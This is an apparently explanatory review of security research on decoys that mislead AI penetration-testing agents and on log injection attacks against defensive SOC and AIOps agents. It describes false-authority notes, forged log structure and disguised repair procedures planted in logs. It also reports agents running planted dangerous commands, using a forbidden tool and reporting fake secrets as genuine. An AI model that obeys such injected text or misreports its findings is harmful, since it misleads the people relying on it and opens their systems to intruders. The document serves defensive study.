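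The router is ordinary software with fixed rules. It treats every visitor as normal at first, and as suspect after a burst of requests for missing pages or a request that looks like an attack. It confirms a visitor as an attacker if the visitor uses a fake credential, opens a fake page or endpoint, or sends an attack to one of the predicted places. From then on, the visitor can reach only the copy, which has its own network and storage and a different secret to steal. Deceptive answers also arrive two to four seconds late, to slow the attacker down.

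Roh and colleagues tested this with CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in real web applications. A grading program checks whether the attacker has compromised the application, for example by reading a secret file or running code. The attacking agents knew the application's address and which results counted as a compromise, but not the flaw. They were also instructed to distrust convenient shortcuts.

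Each agent attacked each application once with no defence, once with the static plan described above and once with an extended version. The extended version has a third Opus 4.8 agent that adds new decoys to the copy during the attack, and its router has more rules for confirming an attacker.

The first experiment used Opus 4.8 as the attacker. The researchers had developed the defence on the same tasks, using notes on how this attacker behaved, so the results probably overstate how well the defence works. The second experiment changed the attacker to ARTEX, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The third kept ARTEX but used 20 new flaws that the researchers had not used when designing the defence.

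| Attacker and tasks | Defence | Compromised the real application | Succeeded only on the copy | Reported a planted secret as genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | None | 26/40 | – | – |
| | Static plan | 5/40 | Not recorded | 0/40 |
| | Extended | 1/40 | Not recorded | 0/40 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | None | 20/40 | – | – |
| | Static plan | 0/40 | 14/40 | 7/40 |
| | Extended | 0/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 |
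| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | None | 15/20 | – | – |
| | Static plan | 0/20 | 12/20 | 3/20 |
| | Extended | 0/20 | 14/20 | 6/20 |

With the static plan, only 31 of ARTEX's first 40 tasks produced a valid run. ARTEX used a forbidden web tool in seven of the others, and the set-up failed in two. None of the invalid runs ended in a compromise either.

An observed success rate of zero also needs a margin of error. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the p that makes this chance 2.5%, which is p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n). ARTEX had compromised 30 applications that also had a valid run under the static plan, and n = 30 gives an upper limit of 11.6%. The data are therefore compatible with a defence that fails about one time in nine, even on these tasks.

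ARTEX kept working and exploited the applications about as well as before, but its exploits worked on the copy and did no damage to the real application. On the first 40 tasks, they succeeded in 14 cases under the static plan and 21 under the extended one, compared with 20 on the undefended originals.

The real application is exposed until the router confirms the attacker. With the static plan, confirmation took a median of six requests and 27 seconds on the first 40 tasks. In two of the 31 valid runs, attack requests reached the real application before confirmation, though they did no damage. The agent that read the code had listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. For the other applications, protection depended on ARTEX trying enough wrong places to hit a decoy elsewhere, and an attacker who already knew the flaw could go straight to it. In one run, ARTEX sent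 31,409 requests to a nonexistent page before it opened a decoy.

Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with simple blocking, in which the router would use the same signals to cut the attacker off. Blocking might have kept the real application just as safe. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say how much the decoys add to an ordinary web application firewall, which filters out hostile requests. A decoy copy might have one advantage over blocking, because an attacker who gets an error message knows the attack has been detected and may start again from a new address. The experiments could not test this, because each attacker's requests came through a separate channel and the router could always link them to that attacker. On the internet, the router would treat an attacker with a new address as a new, normal visitor.

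Real users could also end up on the copy, where they would see a fake application and might lose their work. In 117 runs the router never confirmed the test visitor, a program that followed links. Unlike real users, the program did not log in, search or upload anything.

### Reporting a secret that does not exist

Protecting an application and misleading its attacker are separate effects, and a defence can have one without the other. In the runs with decoys, ARTEX never compromised a real application, but it reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In 20 of those 30 runs it had no working exploit, even on the copy, so the false result came from the bait alone. In its 80 runs with decoys, Opus 4.8 compromised six real applications and submitted no planted secrets.

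The counting method explains part of this difference. Opus 4.8 wrote a single answer to a file. For ARTEX, the researchers' software searched the findings, the report and then the command output for the first value in the right format. The search found a planted secret in 55 runs. ARTEX had not recorded the secret as a finding in 18 of those runs and had questioned it in another seven, which left the 30. The two attackers also ran on different models, and Opus 4.8 had more specific instructions, which named leaked credentials and backup files as possible bait and asked it to note any decoys. The results therefore do not establish that Opus 4.8 is inherently harder to fool.

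ARTEX sometimes noticed good reasons to doubt what it read. In one run it saw that an endpoint returned the same secret no matter what it requested, and reported success for a connection that could not have worked. Ten of its reports called some item a decoy or a trap, but five of those still presented another planted value as real. In one case it tried a leaked administrator password, concluded from the failed login that the password was a decoy, and then reported a secret key from the same file as genuine.

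Wang, Zhao and colleagues found many more false claims in the AgentSnare tests. They measured the share of an agent's claims to have completed its task that rested on evidence from the decoy:

SubDefuse = |P_D| / |P|,

where P is the set of all valid claims and P_D the set of those based on the decoy. With AgentSnare, the share was 648 of 724, or 89.5%. With Cowrie it was 85 of 294, so the more convincing decoy increased both the number of claims and the share that were false. The agents made about four claims per run with AgentSnare, and repeated claims count separately, so the figure does not mean that nine out of ten final reports would be wrong.

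For Claude Opus 4.6, the share was 242 of 263. It is an older model than the one that submitted no planted secrets in Roh and colleagues' tests. However, it was the strongest attacker in the AgentSnare tests, exploiting 13 of 15 undefended applications, and it still accepted false evidence.

### Decoys compared with fixing the flaw

Decoys are less worthwhile if a simpler measure protects the system equally well. Raditio Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, examined this in *Optional Traps* using a small practice service that stored records. A debugging page leaked a real key, which anyone could use to export the records.

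Ghifiardi first placed decoys beside the leak, including a backup file with a canary key and what looked like an outdated internal interface. A model with 9.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) read the real key and exported the records in six requests. It did the same in a second session, where the decoys adapted to the visitor, and it touched no decoys in either session. An agent with a working route has no reason to explore others. The AgentSnare researchers saw the same thing when larger models ignored fixed clues.

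The main experiment used an even smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, in 60 sessions. The agent exported the records in all 20 sessions in which the leak was open, and in none of the 20 in which Ghifiardi had closed the debugging page. In the last 20 sessions, the page returned a canary key instead of the real one, and the agent again never succeeded. The canary identified the attacker and cut off its access in 19 of those sessions. The decoy therefore helped with detection, but the experiment could not show any added prevention because the repair alone had already reduced the agent's successes to zero.

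This is consistent with the much larger effect that Roh and colleagues measured. Their defending agents had to protect applications whose flaws they did not know, while Ghifiardi knew about the leak and could close it. An owner who knows about a flaw should fix it first, and decoys are more useful against the flaws that remain. Even then, the owner could also use the list of likely attack points that Roh and colleagues' first agent makes to decide what to inspect and repair. Their experiments do not show how many of the attacks such repairs would have prevented.

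*Optional Traps* also reports that decoys can fool an organisation's own agents. In a test with several attacking agents and one legitimate agent, the legitimate one had the correct key in its instructions but still fetched the debugging page, chose the key it found there and lost its access. This happened in only one session, and in another a legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. Still, contact with a decoy is weaker evidence of an attack when honest visitors include agents that try whatever looks useful. Ghifiardi recommends responding to a decoy alarm with temporary measures, like the 15-minute lockout in these tests.

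Both models were tiny by current standards and ran on the researcher's own computer. Several attacks failed only because the model used a wrong address or ran out of time. In one test with several agents, all 90 attempts to export records went to an address that did not exist. Results from such models are weak evidence of how often a leading model would fall for a decoy. The finding that legitimate agents can fall for one also needs testing with the models that companies use.

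### What a false finding costs the client

None of these experiments measured how a false finding harms the client of an authorised test, but they suggest that the most obvious harm would be wasted work. A leaked key usually counts as a serious problem, so the client's staff would look for the system it opens, try to replace the key and check whether anyone had misused it. If they do not know about the decoys, they may spend days on a key that never opened anything.

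The missed weakness is probably more serious. Every application in the tests by Roh and colleagues contained a real, exploitable flaw. In the 20 runs where ARTEX reported a planted secret and had no working exploit, a client would have received a report with an alarming finding but no proof of the real flaw. After replacing the key, the client might believe that the test had succeeded. An empty report would at least have led the client to ask whether the agent had looked hard enough.

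Decoys also use up time that the client has paid for. AgentSnare drew half of the attackers' tool calls, which in a test with a fixed budget would have left fewer for the real application. The copy in the *Gingerbread House* experiments wastes less of that time because it runs the same code as the original. An exploit that works on the copy therefore reveals a flaw that the client really has, even though the secret it returns is fake. The client could fix that flaw but would learn little about whether the router and the other defences around the original would have stopped the attack.

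The owner of the decoys can remove many false findings before anyone acts on them. The system that Roh and colleagues built fills in new fake values for every run, so searching the report for those exact values would find any that the agent had copied. This requires the team that plants the decoys to know about the test, which it may not in a large organisation. The search also wouldn't reveal the missed flaw, so the client would have to repeat the affected part of the test with the decoys switched off.

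## Can an agent tell that it is being deceived?

To avoid a decoy, an agent has to notice a clue, conclude that it is a sign of deception, and change its behaviour. It can fail at any of these steps. Suppose a login server accepts any password. An agent that gets in on its first attempt may never try a second password, so it sees nothing odd. Another may notice that every password works but record this as a serious weakness. A third may write that the server is probably a honeypot and attack it anyway.

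An agent can recognise one part of a deception and miss the rest. In the *Say Shibboleth* tests, some agents recognised an injection without concluding that the server was a trap, and ARTEX sometimes called one planted item a decoy but reported another as genuine.

### Explaining the clues to the agent

Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested whether knowledge of honeypots helps an attacking agent. In their system, a language model chooses from a fixed set of probes and ordinary software runs them. The model then decides whether each service is real, a honeypot or absent. One version of the agent received only the raw results. The other also received notes from the software pointing out known honeypot clues, and its prompt gave a rule for interpreting them. Both versions used the same models, probes and targets.

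The targets included three free honeypots: Cowrie, which imitates a server for SSH, the usual remote login protocol; Conpot, which imitates industrial controllers; and GasPot, which imitates the tank gauges at petrol stations. The researchers combined these with a real SSH server in eleven network set-ups and ran each set-up twelve times with each of three open models of about 30 billion parameters. Of the study's 1,544 reports, 792 came from the two matched versions and the rest from two older tools.

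The uninformed version correctly identified 189 of 1,008 honeypot services (19%), and the informed version identified 979 (97%). The informed version mistook the real SSH server for a honeypot in one of 142 cases (0.7%), compared with seven of 142 for the uninformed version. On the Conpot and GasPot services, known clues were available to the uninformed version in 853 of 857 cases and to the informed version in all 861, so the uninformed version's main difficulty was interpreting the clues.

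However, the jump from 19% to 97% probably overstates the benefit. The industrial honeypots Conpot and GasPot provided 864 of the 1,008 honeypot services, and no set-up contained a real industrial device. An agent that called every industrial service a honeypot would have been right every time. SSH is a fairer test because the agent could meet either Cowrie or a real server. Identification of Cowrie rose from 98 of 144 (68%) to 141 of 144 (98%). One model, Gemma 4, identified Cowrie every time without help.

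PentestGPT, one of the older tools, often got no response to interpret. Industrial honeypots reply only to requests in the right format, and PentestGPT mostly used general network tools that do not send such requests. It reached a verdict on only 382 of the 1,008 honeypot services. In another 115 cases, it made up a finding about a service it had never contacted.

Cordeiro and colleagues also showed that an agent can disable or corrupt some honeypot software after recognising it. They reported the flaws to the software's maintainers before publication.

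### Decoys without published clues

The notes in the informed version described flaws that researchers had already found in well-known honeypots. A company's own decoys may have different flaws, so the uninformed agents are a better guide to how an attacker would do against those decoys. These agents sometimes noticed general inconsistencies that could also expose an unfamiliar decoy, such as a server that accepted nonsense logins or a device that gave the same reply to every request. But this worked mainly on SSH and web services, which are common in training data. On Modbus, a protocol for industrial equipment, the uninformed version of Rouxii missed the honeypot in all 216 cases.

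The experiments by Roh and colleagues come closer to this situation because their defending agents wrote new decoys for each application. ARTEX fell for the decoys despite its general warning about shortcuts. In the static version of the defence, it also had an unintended clue, because links to decoys contained a label that included ARTEX's own name. This label appeared in the records of 40 of 58 runs.

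ARTEX reported twice as many planted secrets in the extended version, which used a neutral label. The label may not explain the difference, because the extended version also added decoys during the attack. Still, neither the general warning nor the visible clue reliably protected ARTEX. Opus 4.8 did better, so a stronger model with a more specific warning may not need a list of known clues.

### Weighing suspicion against cost

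An agent is rarely certain that a machine is a decoy, so it has to decide how much effort to put into finding out. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) used a formula to make this decision. Their attacker, CAI running on o3-mini (an OpenAI model from January 2025), faced 12 vulnerable real machines and eight honeypots.

Before the agent attacks a machine, software compares the machine's replies with those of known honeypots and real servers. It gives the machine a score b between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that it looks more genuine, and rejects machines that score below 0.5. It ranks the others by

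s = bV − (1 − b)P − μc.

V is the severity of the machine's known flaw, from 0 to 1. P is the penalty for entering a honeypot, which the researchers set at 0.438. c is the money the agent has already spent on the machine. The weight μ starts at 10, rises when the agent spends faster than planned and falls when it spends more slowly.

Suppose two machines both have a flaw of severity 0.9 and score 0.7 and 0.55 for looking genuine. Before the agent spends anything, their rankings are about 0.50 and 0.30, so it attacks the more genuine-looking machine. If it spends three cents there without success and μ is still 10, that machine's ranking falls to 0.20. The agent then switches to the more suspicious machine, which now ranks higher because nothing has been spent on it.

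After a break-in, another check tests whether the machine's commands behave like those of a real operating system. The check then makes the machine send data to a collector the attacker controls. If too little data arrives, the agent treats the machine as a honeypot and abandons it.

The check before entry rejected four of the eight honeypots and none of the real machines. The check after entry classified all 16 tested cases correctly, but the researchers had let only the real machines connect to the collector. A well-protected real server may also block outgoing connections, in which case the agent would mistake it for a honeypot and abandon a successful break-in.

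With a budget of $1, the full system did no better than choosing machines at random. With $5, it broke into an average of 3.66 real machines, compared with 2.33 for random choice and 3.00 when the agent divided its budget equally. The agent could break into only four of the 12 real machines, so 3.66 was close to its limit. Each average comes from only three runs.

Avoiding honeypots explains little of this advantage. In this test, knowing when to give up on a machine mattered more than detecting honeypots in advance. At $5, the full system wasted $0.18 on honeypots, compared with $0.20 for random choice. When Xie and colleagues removed the check before entry, the waste rose to $0.61, but the agent still broke into 3.33 real machines. When they removed the cost term μc, it broke into only 0.33, because it no longer moved on from machines where it was making no progress.

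### Attacking a trap after recognising it

A formula like this one automatically turns suspicion into action, but a model that makes its own decisions may not act on its suspicion. Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) studied this in *Hacking the Hackers* using *Honeyquest* (2024), a questionnaire originally designed for people. It shows material such as file lists and web server logs, and asks which lines the participant would attack and which look like traps. The researchers, who work for the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, gave 174 questions to 21 models and compared the 10,962 answers with earlier answers from 47 people.

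The models fell for traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the people. When a model mentioned a suspected trap in its reasoning, it attacked a trap 73.4% of the time and correctly avoided it 20% of the time. Models that recognised more traps were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73%, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and fell for 68%.

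Some of the examples in *Hacking the Hackers* suggest that the 73.4% figure may overstate the gap between recognition and action. In one, Kimi K2.5 identifies two lines as decoys and then attacks a different line, which is also a trap, so its action is consistent with its assessment. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 attacks a planted line after concluding that nothing there looks like deliberate bait, so it has not recognised the trap. Claude Opus 4.7 is a clearer example of the gap, because it considers that an implausibly old server version might be a honeypot and decides to probe it anyway.

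The questionnaire also let a model mark both a trap and a real weakness without using up a budget or raising an alarm. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstrMD, 2026) points out that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. The lack of a penalty for choosing a trap may explain why traps did not significantly reduce the models' interest in real weaknesses, whereas people's interest fell by 22%. When an agent's tool calls are limited, as they were in the AgentSnare tests, attacking a trap uses up some of those calls.

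The gap was smaller in the Rouxii study, which also asked its agents for their next action. Agents warned that honeypots were present proposed attacking 225 of the 1,072 services they had called honeypots (21%), and agents given no warning proposed attacking 53 of 196 (27%). Some of these choices were probably deliberate, because the list of possible actions included attacking a known honeypot. Agents that read logs can also detect a manipulation without resisting it, as happened in the LogJack tests.

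### What a warning does to people and to agents

People do not necessarily avoid decoys after a warning either. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the Tularosa Study, in which more than 130 professional testers each spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half of the testers, the network also had 50 decoys that answered scans but could not be exploited. Some testers in each half read a warning that there might be deception on the network. The analysis covered 123 people in the resulting four groups.

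Decoys reduced the average number of real machines that testers targeted from 32 to 23. Among testers whose network had decoys, those with the warning attacked an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for those without it, and reached their first decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the vague warning made people look for the deception. One tester wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), testers who believed deception was present were also more likely to express confusion and self-doubt.

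The Tularosa results show that general suspicion can waste an attacker's time even when it is justified. They do not show that people ignore their own conclusions as often as models do, because the testers knew only that decoys might be present, while the models in the questionnaire had often pointed to a particular trap.

Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, tested warnings on ten AI models in a live environment on Amazon's cloud service and found that warned agents were significantly less likely to reach the most harmful outcomes. Awareness of traps made little difference in the questionnaire, which hrbrmstrMD sees as a conflict, but the two experiments measured different things. An agent can keep taking bait and still achieve less, as the warned people in the Tularosa Study did when they spent their time on decoys.

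### The cost of suspecting everything

An agent that treats everything as a decoy cannot be fooled by one, but it also finds no real weaknesses. Suppose a client's network has 100 apparent weaknesses, of which 10 are decoys and 90 are real. An agent flags 90% of the decoys as decoys, but also 20% of the real weaknesses. If it skips everything it flags, it avoids nine decoys but misses 18 real weaknesses.

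If d is the share of decoys, t the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flagged items that are real is

f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + td].

In this example, the share of flagged items that are real weaknesses is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.09), or two-thirds. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the agent would wrongly flag only about one real weakness. The result also depends on how common decoys are. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in five apparent industrial systems on the internet are honeypots or otherwise anomalous. If 20 of the 100 items were decoys, the agent with the 20% false alarm rate would flag 18 decoys and 16 real weaknesses.

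A false alarm rate of 20% is realistic for some tools. In the Rouxii study, PentestGPT called the real SSH server a honeypot in 19 of the 101 runs where it reached a verdict. Across all runs, it flagged the real server in 19 of 144 and the Cowrie honeypot in 8 of 144. The other older tool, HackingBuddy, flagged the real server 35 times out of 198 and Cowrie 31 times. Both tools flagged the real server more often than the fake one, so their flags were useless for deciding which servers to skip.

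An opponent can also cause false alarms deliberately. In one test in Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), a fake penetration-test report labelled real targets as canaries. Across four models, including GPT-5.6 Cyber, runs that reached at least one objective fell from 39 of 40 to two. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, although the targets were still exploitable. Stronger models may be harder to deter. When Tracebit combined this report with eight other tricks, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in eight of 10 runs. An intruder could disrupt an authorised test in the same way by labelling a backdoor as one of the client's decoys.

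A criminal needs only one way in, so they can skip targets that might be decoys. Skipping them is a bigger problem for an authorised tester, who is supposed to find as many weaknesses as possible. The tester's agent can instead list suspected decoys separately, and the client can compare that list with its record of where it placed decoys.

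## How can an intruder mislead a defensive agent through logs?

An intruder usually can't edit a company's logs but can choose the text that goes into some fields, such as the user-agent string or an attempted username. That text can make the attack look harmless to the AI agent investigating it, or get the agent to run a command.

### One request, from the server to the verdict

Suppose an intruder tests an online shop for SQL injection by adding database code to the address of a product page. The intruder also uses the request's user-agent field to claim that the shop's security team has approved this traffic. The server answers and logs the time, the visitor's network address, the requested page, the user agent and the result. The logging software has worked correctly, because an accurate record has to include what the visitor sent.

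Another program copies the line to the company's central log store, where a detection rule recognises the database code and raises an alert. The SOC agent searches the store for related events, and its software puts the matching lines into the model's input. The evidence of the attack and the false note are in the same line, so the model receives both. If the model treats the note as true, it classifies the alert as a false alarm, and the alert may close without anyone looking at it.

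*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) gives an example in which the requested URL contained an obvious SQL injection and a forged ending to the log, followed by a false verdict. The model summarized the request as "routine application traffic". In most indirect prompt injection, the attacker has to put text in a document or web page and wait for an agent to fetch it. Here, the defender's own systems collect the text, and one request delivers both the attack and the instruction to ignore it.

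Log injection is any attack that puts hostile text into a log. Traditionally, the attacker enters line breaks or other special characters in a field so that the log appears to contain an extra entry. Software can prevent this by encoding those characters. Encoding does not stop a false note about approved traffic, because the note leaves the log's format intact and only changes what a reader might conclude from it.

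Decoys can make the problem worse. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that an intruder who can write to a decoy can put any text there, expecting a defender to read it. If a company uses an agent to study activity on its decoys, intruders can therefore send text to that agent.

A model is exposed to less of an intruder's text if it writes a program to search the log instead of reading the log itself. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) presents a tool that works this way. The model sees only some sample lines to learn the log's format, and ordinary code then searches the whole log. A hostile line can still end up in the sample and influence the program. Suggested safeguards include removing suspicious text from the samples, having a person review the program, and generating it several times and comparing the results.

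### Hiding an attack from an agent that only advises

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often text in a log can hide an attack from an AI analyst. For each test condition, they generated 200 artificial logs, 120 of them malicious. In each malicious log, they added one manipulation to a field that an outsider could control. The attacks included SQL injection, logins with stolen passwords and data hidden in requests for domain names. The analyst was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It had no tools, so a manipulation could mislead people who relied on its answers but could not make it take any other action.

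The researchers compared four kinds of manipulation:

- A direct override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
- False authority is a claim that a SOC administrator or team leader has already approved the event.
- Forged structure imitates the end of the log data and adds what looks like a finished verdict.
- Fake encoding makes an instruction look like encoded data, although the words remain in plain English.

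The model had to label each event, summarise it or recommend a response. A manipulation succeeded if the model labelled an attack benign, wrote a summary that omitted the attack or described it as harmless, or recommended no action.

Pandey and Bhujang tested each combination with four levels of defence. With no defence, the software pasted the fields directly into the model's input. The next level put each field in labelled tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two kept these tags and either replaced suspicious keywords or limited the model to a few fixed answers. The table gives the success rates of the two kinds of manipulation that worked well.

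| Task | Manipulation | No defence | Tagged fields | Tags and keyword filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the event | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise it | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
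| | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

When logs contained a false claim of approval ("false authority"), the undefended classifier labelled 68% of the attacks benign. It labelled none benign when the log contained a direct override or fake encoding, so it was able to recognise these types of attack. It gave the claim of approval more weight than the signs of an attack in the same record.

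Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. A label has only a few possible values, but writing a summary involves deciding which facts to mention and how serious to make them sound. With no defence, forged structure corrupted 96% of the summaries. The corrupted summaries rarely contained an explicit benign label, so monitoring software searching for that label would have missed most of them. A human analyst who read only the summary would also have had little reason to open the original log.

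Averaged over all tasks and manipulations, the attacks' success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers, the strongest defence. These averages understate how well the attacks would work in practice, because they include direct overrides and fake encoding, which almost always failed and which an intruder would avoid. For the two kinds of manipulation in the table, the average success rate is about 51% with no defence and 24% with fixed answers.

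The defence that worked best on average did not work best for every task. False claims of authority hid 15% of attacks from the classifier with tagged fields, but 33% with fixed answers. With 120 malicious logs per condition, the margin of error is about seven to nine percentage points, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Fixed answers restrict how the model states its verdict, but the model has already read the false claim by then. All these rates cover only malicious logs, so they don't show how often each defence made the model label harmless events as attacks.

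The results apply to one older model reading artificial logs, and the intruder had no chance to learn from failures. Such figures can also become outdated quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, based on earlier research about prompt injection, predicted that a direct override would hide 92% of attacks from the undefended classifier, but the override actually hid none. The 68% for false authority may be just as wrong for a current model, so a company would need to test its own agent.

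### Getting an agent to run a command

A misled agent with access to a command line can run harmful commands as well as give a wrong verdict. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested cloud debugging agents, which read logs to find out why a service has failed and can then run commands to repair it. An ordinary user can often get text into these logs by entering something that causes an error, because the error message includes the input.

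Shah wrote 32 attacks and placed them in realistic records, such as application logs, crash reports and software build output. Some were obvious and claimed to override the system. Others looked like the company's own repair instructions and cited a made-up procedure number. The planted commands would have given an account extra rights, copied out data, changed settings or run a program from the internet. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect.

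The experiment ran each attack five times on each of eight models, for a total of 160 trials per model. In the main condition, the agent's instructions allowed it to run commands to investigate and fix problems. Another condition added an instruction not to execute any fixes. The table shows how often the first dangerous command in a trial was an exact copy of the planted one, with and without this added instruction. The last two columns are for the main condition.

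| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it despite "do not execute" | Ran any dangerous command | Detected the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 8.8% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0.0% | 57.5% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0.0% | 42.5% | 21.3% |
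| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 71.9% |

The instruction not to execute fixes worked well for every model except Llama, but it means a person has to make the repair. That person will probably start from the agent's report, which could still recommend the planted command. *LogJack* measured only which commands the agents ran, but the corrupted summaries in *Poisoning the Watchtower* suggest that a report could be unsafe even if the agent that wrote it could not run commands.

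Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the manipulation in 115 of its 160 trials and never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 31 trials. Shah also gave each model ten harmless records, five times each, and Sonnet ran no dangerous commands in those 50 trials. The hostile text therefore seems to have influenced Sonnet's actions even though Sonnet did not follow it directly.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are harder to interpret. It detected the manipulation in 80% of trials and ran a dangerous command in 15.6%, but it also ran one in 18% of the trials with harmless records, so some of its risky behaviour may have nothing to do with an attacker. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the harmless trials. Some of the harmless records described repairs that someone had already completed, and an agent that treats such a description as an order could cause damage without any attacker.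 Shah's software identified dangerous commands by fixed text patterns that nobody had validated, so it may have misclassified some commands.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a planted command suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address. It then ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system. A person who saw only that the agent had removed something malicious might wrongly conclude that the attack had failed.

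Planted text that looked like a normal procedure worked much better than an obvious command. GPT-4o did not follow one of the obvious attacks in any of five trials, but it followed one of the disguised ones in all five. When Devstral ran a planted command, its stated reason was that "the resolution is documented in the logs". Real incident records often contain repair instructions, so an agent that ignored them all would be less useful.

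Shah also tested commercial prompt-injection filters. Microsoft's Prompt Shield detected one of the 32 attacks, the most obvious one, and Google's Model Armor detected none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also detected one, but flagged a harmless record too. Amazon's filter does not inspect the results of tool calls, so it could not have caught the attacks. The filters did detect the same attacks when the surrounding log text was removed. According to Shah, timestamps, service names and error codes make a planted instruction look like the legitimate text around it. Filters may do better on other material, but these results are a reason to test them on whole log entries.

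### False explanations for real errors

An attacker can also get an agent to choose a harmful action without telling it to disobey anyone. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, demonstrated this on AI agents for IT operations, a use of AI that the industry calls AIOps. These agents diagnose faults and then propose or carry out repairs. They read telemetry, which includes logs, measurements such as network traffic, and traces that follow a request from one service to the next.

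The attacker first finds out which software the target runs, using only the target's public website or API. An automated tool then sends many faulty requests, such as requests for pages that do not exist, and puts a short text in every field it can change. Error records usually include the input that caused the error, so some of the text ends up in the telemetry. On a practice social network, 120 requests left 29 records containing the attacker's text.

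In the text, the attacker gives a false explanation for the errors and suggests a repair that fits it. For example, the attacker might blame the failed requests on an incompatible version of a program and recommend an older version with a flaw that the attacker can exploit. The errors are real, because the attacker caused them. In a typical set-up, a large number of errors also triggers the alert that starts the agent, so the attacker can influence when the agent starts reading as well as what it reads. The threshold in the experiments was 100 errors in a minute.

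Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials on three practice applications, with two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious software source, install an old version with known flaws or weaken a security setting. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of trials, with a rate of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1. A language model judged whether each proposal matched the attacker's goal, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

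For comparison, the researchers tried ten common prompt injections in the set-up that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. In about half of these runs, the agent recognised the attempt as malicious and suggested countermeasures. Of the detectors they tested, only DataSentinel, a research detector, caught any of the false repairs, and it caught 15%. Both findings fit Shah's results with disguised procedures and suggest that testing a defensive agent with standard injection phrases can give false confidence.

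Agents sometimes made the attacker's false explanation more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and added it to its diagnosis, although the attacker's text had not mentioned it. A human reviewer would then see a true internal detail next to the false cause. Requiring a person to approve the repair may be less protective than it sounds if that person has only the agent's diagnosis.

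The attack failed more often on a hotel reservation system, but still succeeded in 82% of trials. The attacker could influence only one kind of record there, traces containing the requested web addresses. Web addresses can't contain ordinary spaces, so the system replaced the spaces with codes, and the agent sometimes ignored the distorted text. On an online shop, where the attack succeeded in 92% of trials, the attacker's text was mixed with so many other records that the agent sometimes didn't find it.

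### Removing the attacker's words

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from the telemetry before the agent reads it. Before deploying the agent, the defender runs the attack tool on the company's own application, with a unique marker in place of the hostile text. If the marker then appears in a record, an outsider can control the field that contains it. A language model writes a pattern that locates this field in similar records, and software tests the pattern on several examples.

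During normal operation, ordinary software applies these patterns and replaces each untrusted value with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can tell when the same user appears in several records. People can still read the originals. The software replaces everything an outsider could have written in a field, so it does not need to identify malicious text as a filter would.

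With this defence in place, none of the original attacks succeeded. To check that the agent remained useful, the researchers gave it 12 tasks involving ordinary faults, three times each. It completed 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it. These results show no sign of a large loss in usefulness, but the sample is small and the agent failed half the runs even without the defence.

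AIOpsShield depends on finding all the fields that an outsider can control. The preparation could miss a field on a rarely used page or in a new version of the application, and some logs are too irregular for a pattern to match. Defenders have an advantage in finding these fields because they can read the source code, which attackers usually can't. AIOpsShield also doesn't protect against hostile text that reaches the agent by another route, such as a malicious tool.

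Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on SOC agents too, but the defence may be harder to transfer. The words a visitor typed don't matter for most ordinary faults, so the software can safely replace them with labels. In a security investigation, those words are often the evidence. If someone tries a few passwords on hundreds of accounts, the agent can still recognise the pattern when labels replace the usernames. But an SQL injection can put database code in the requested address, and a label would hide that code.

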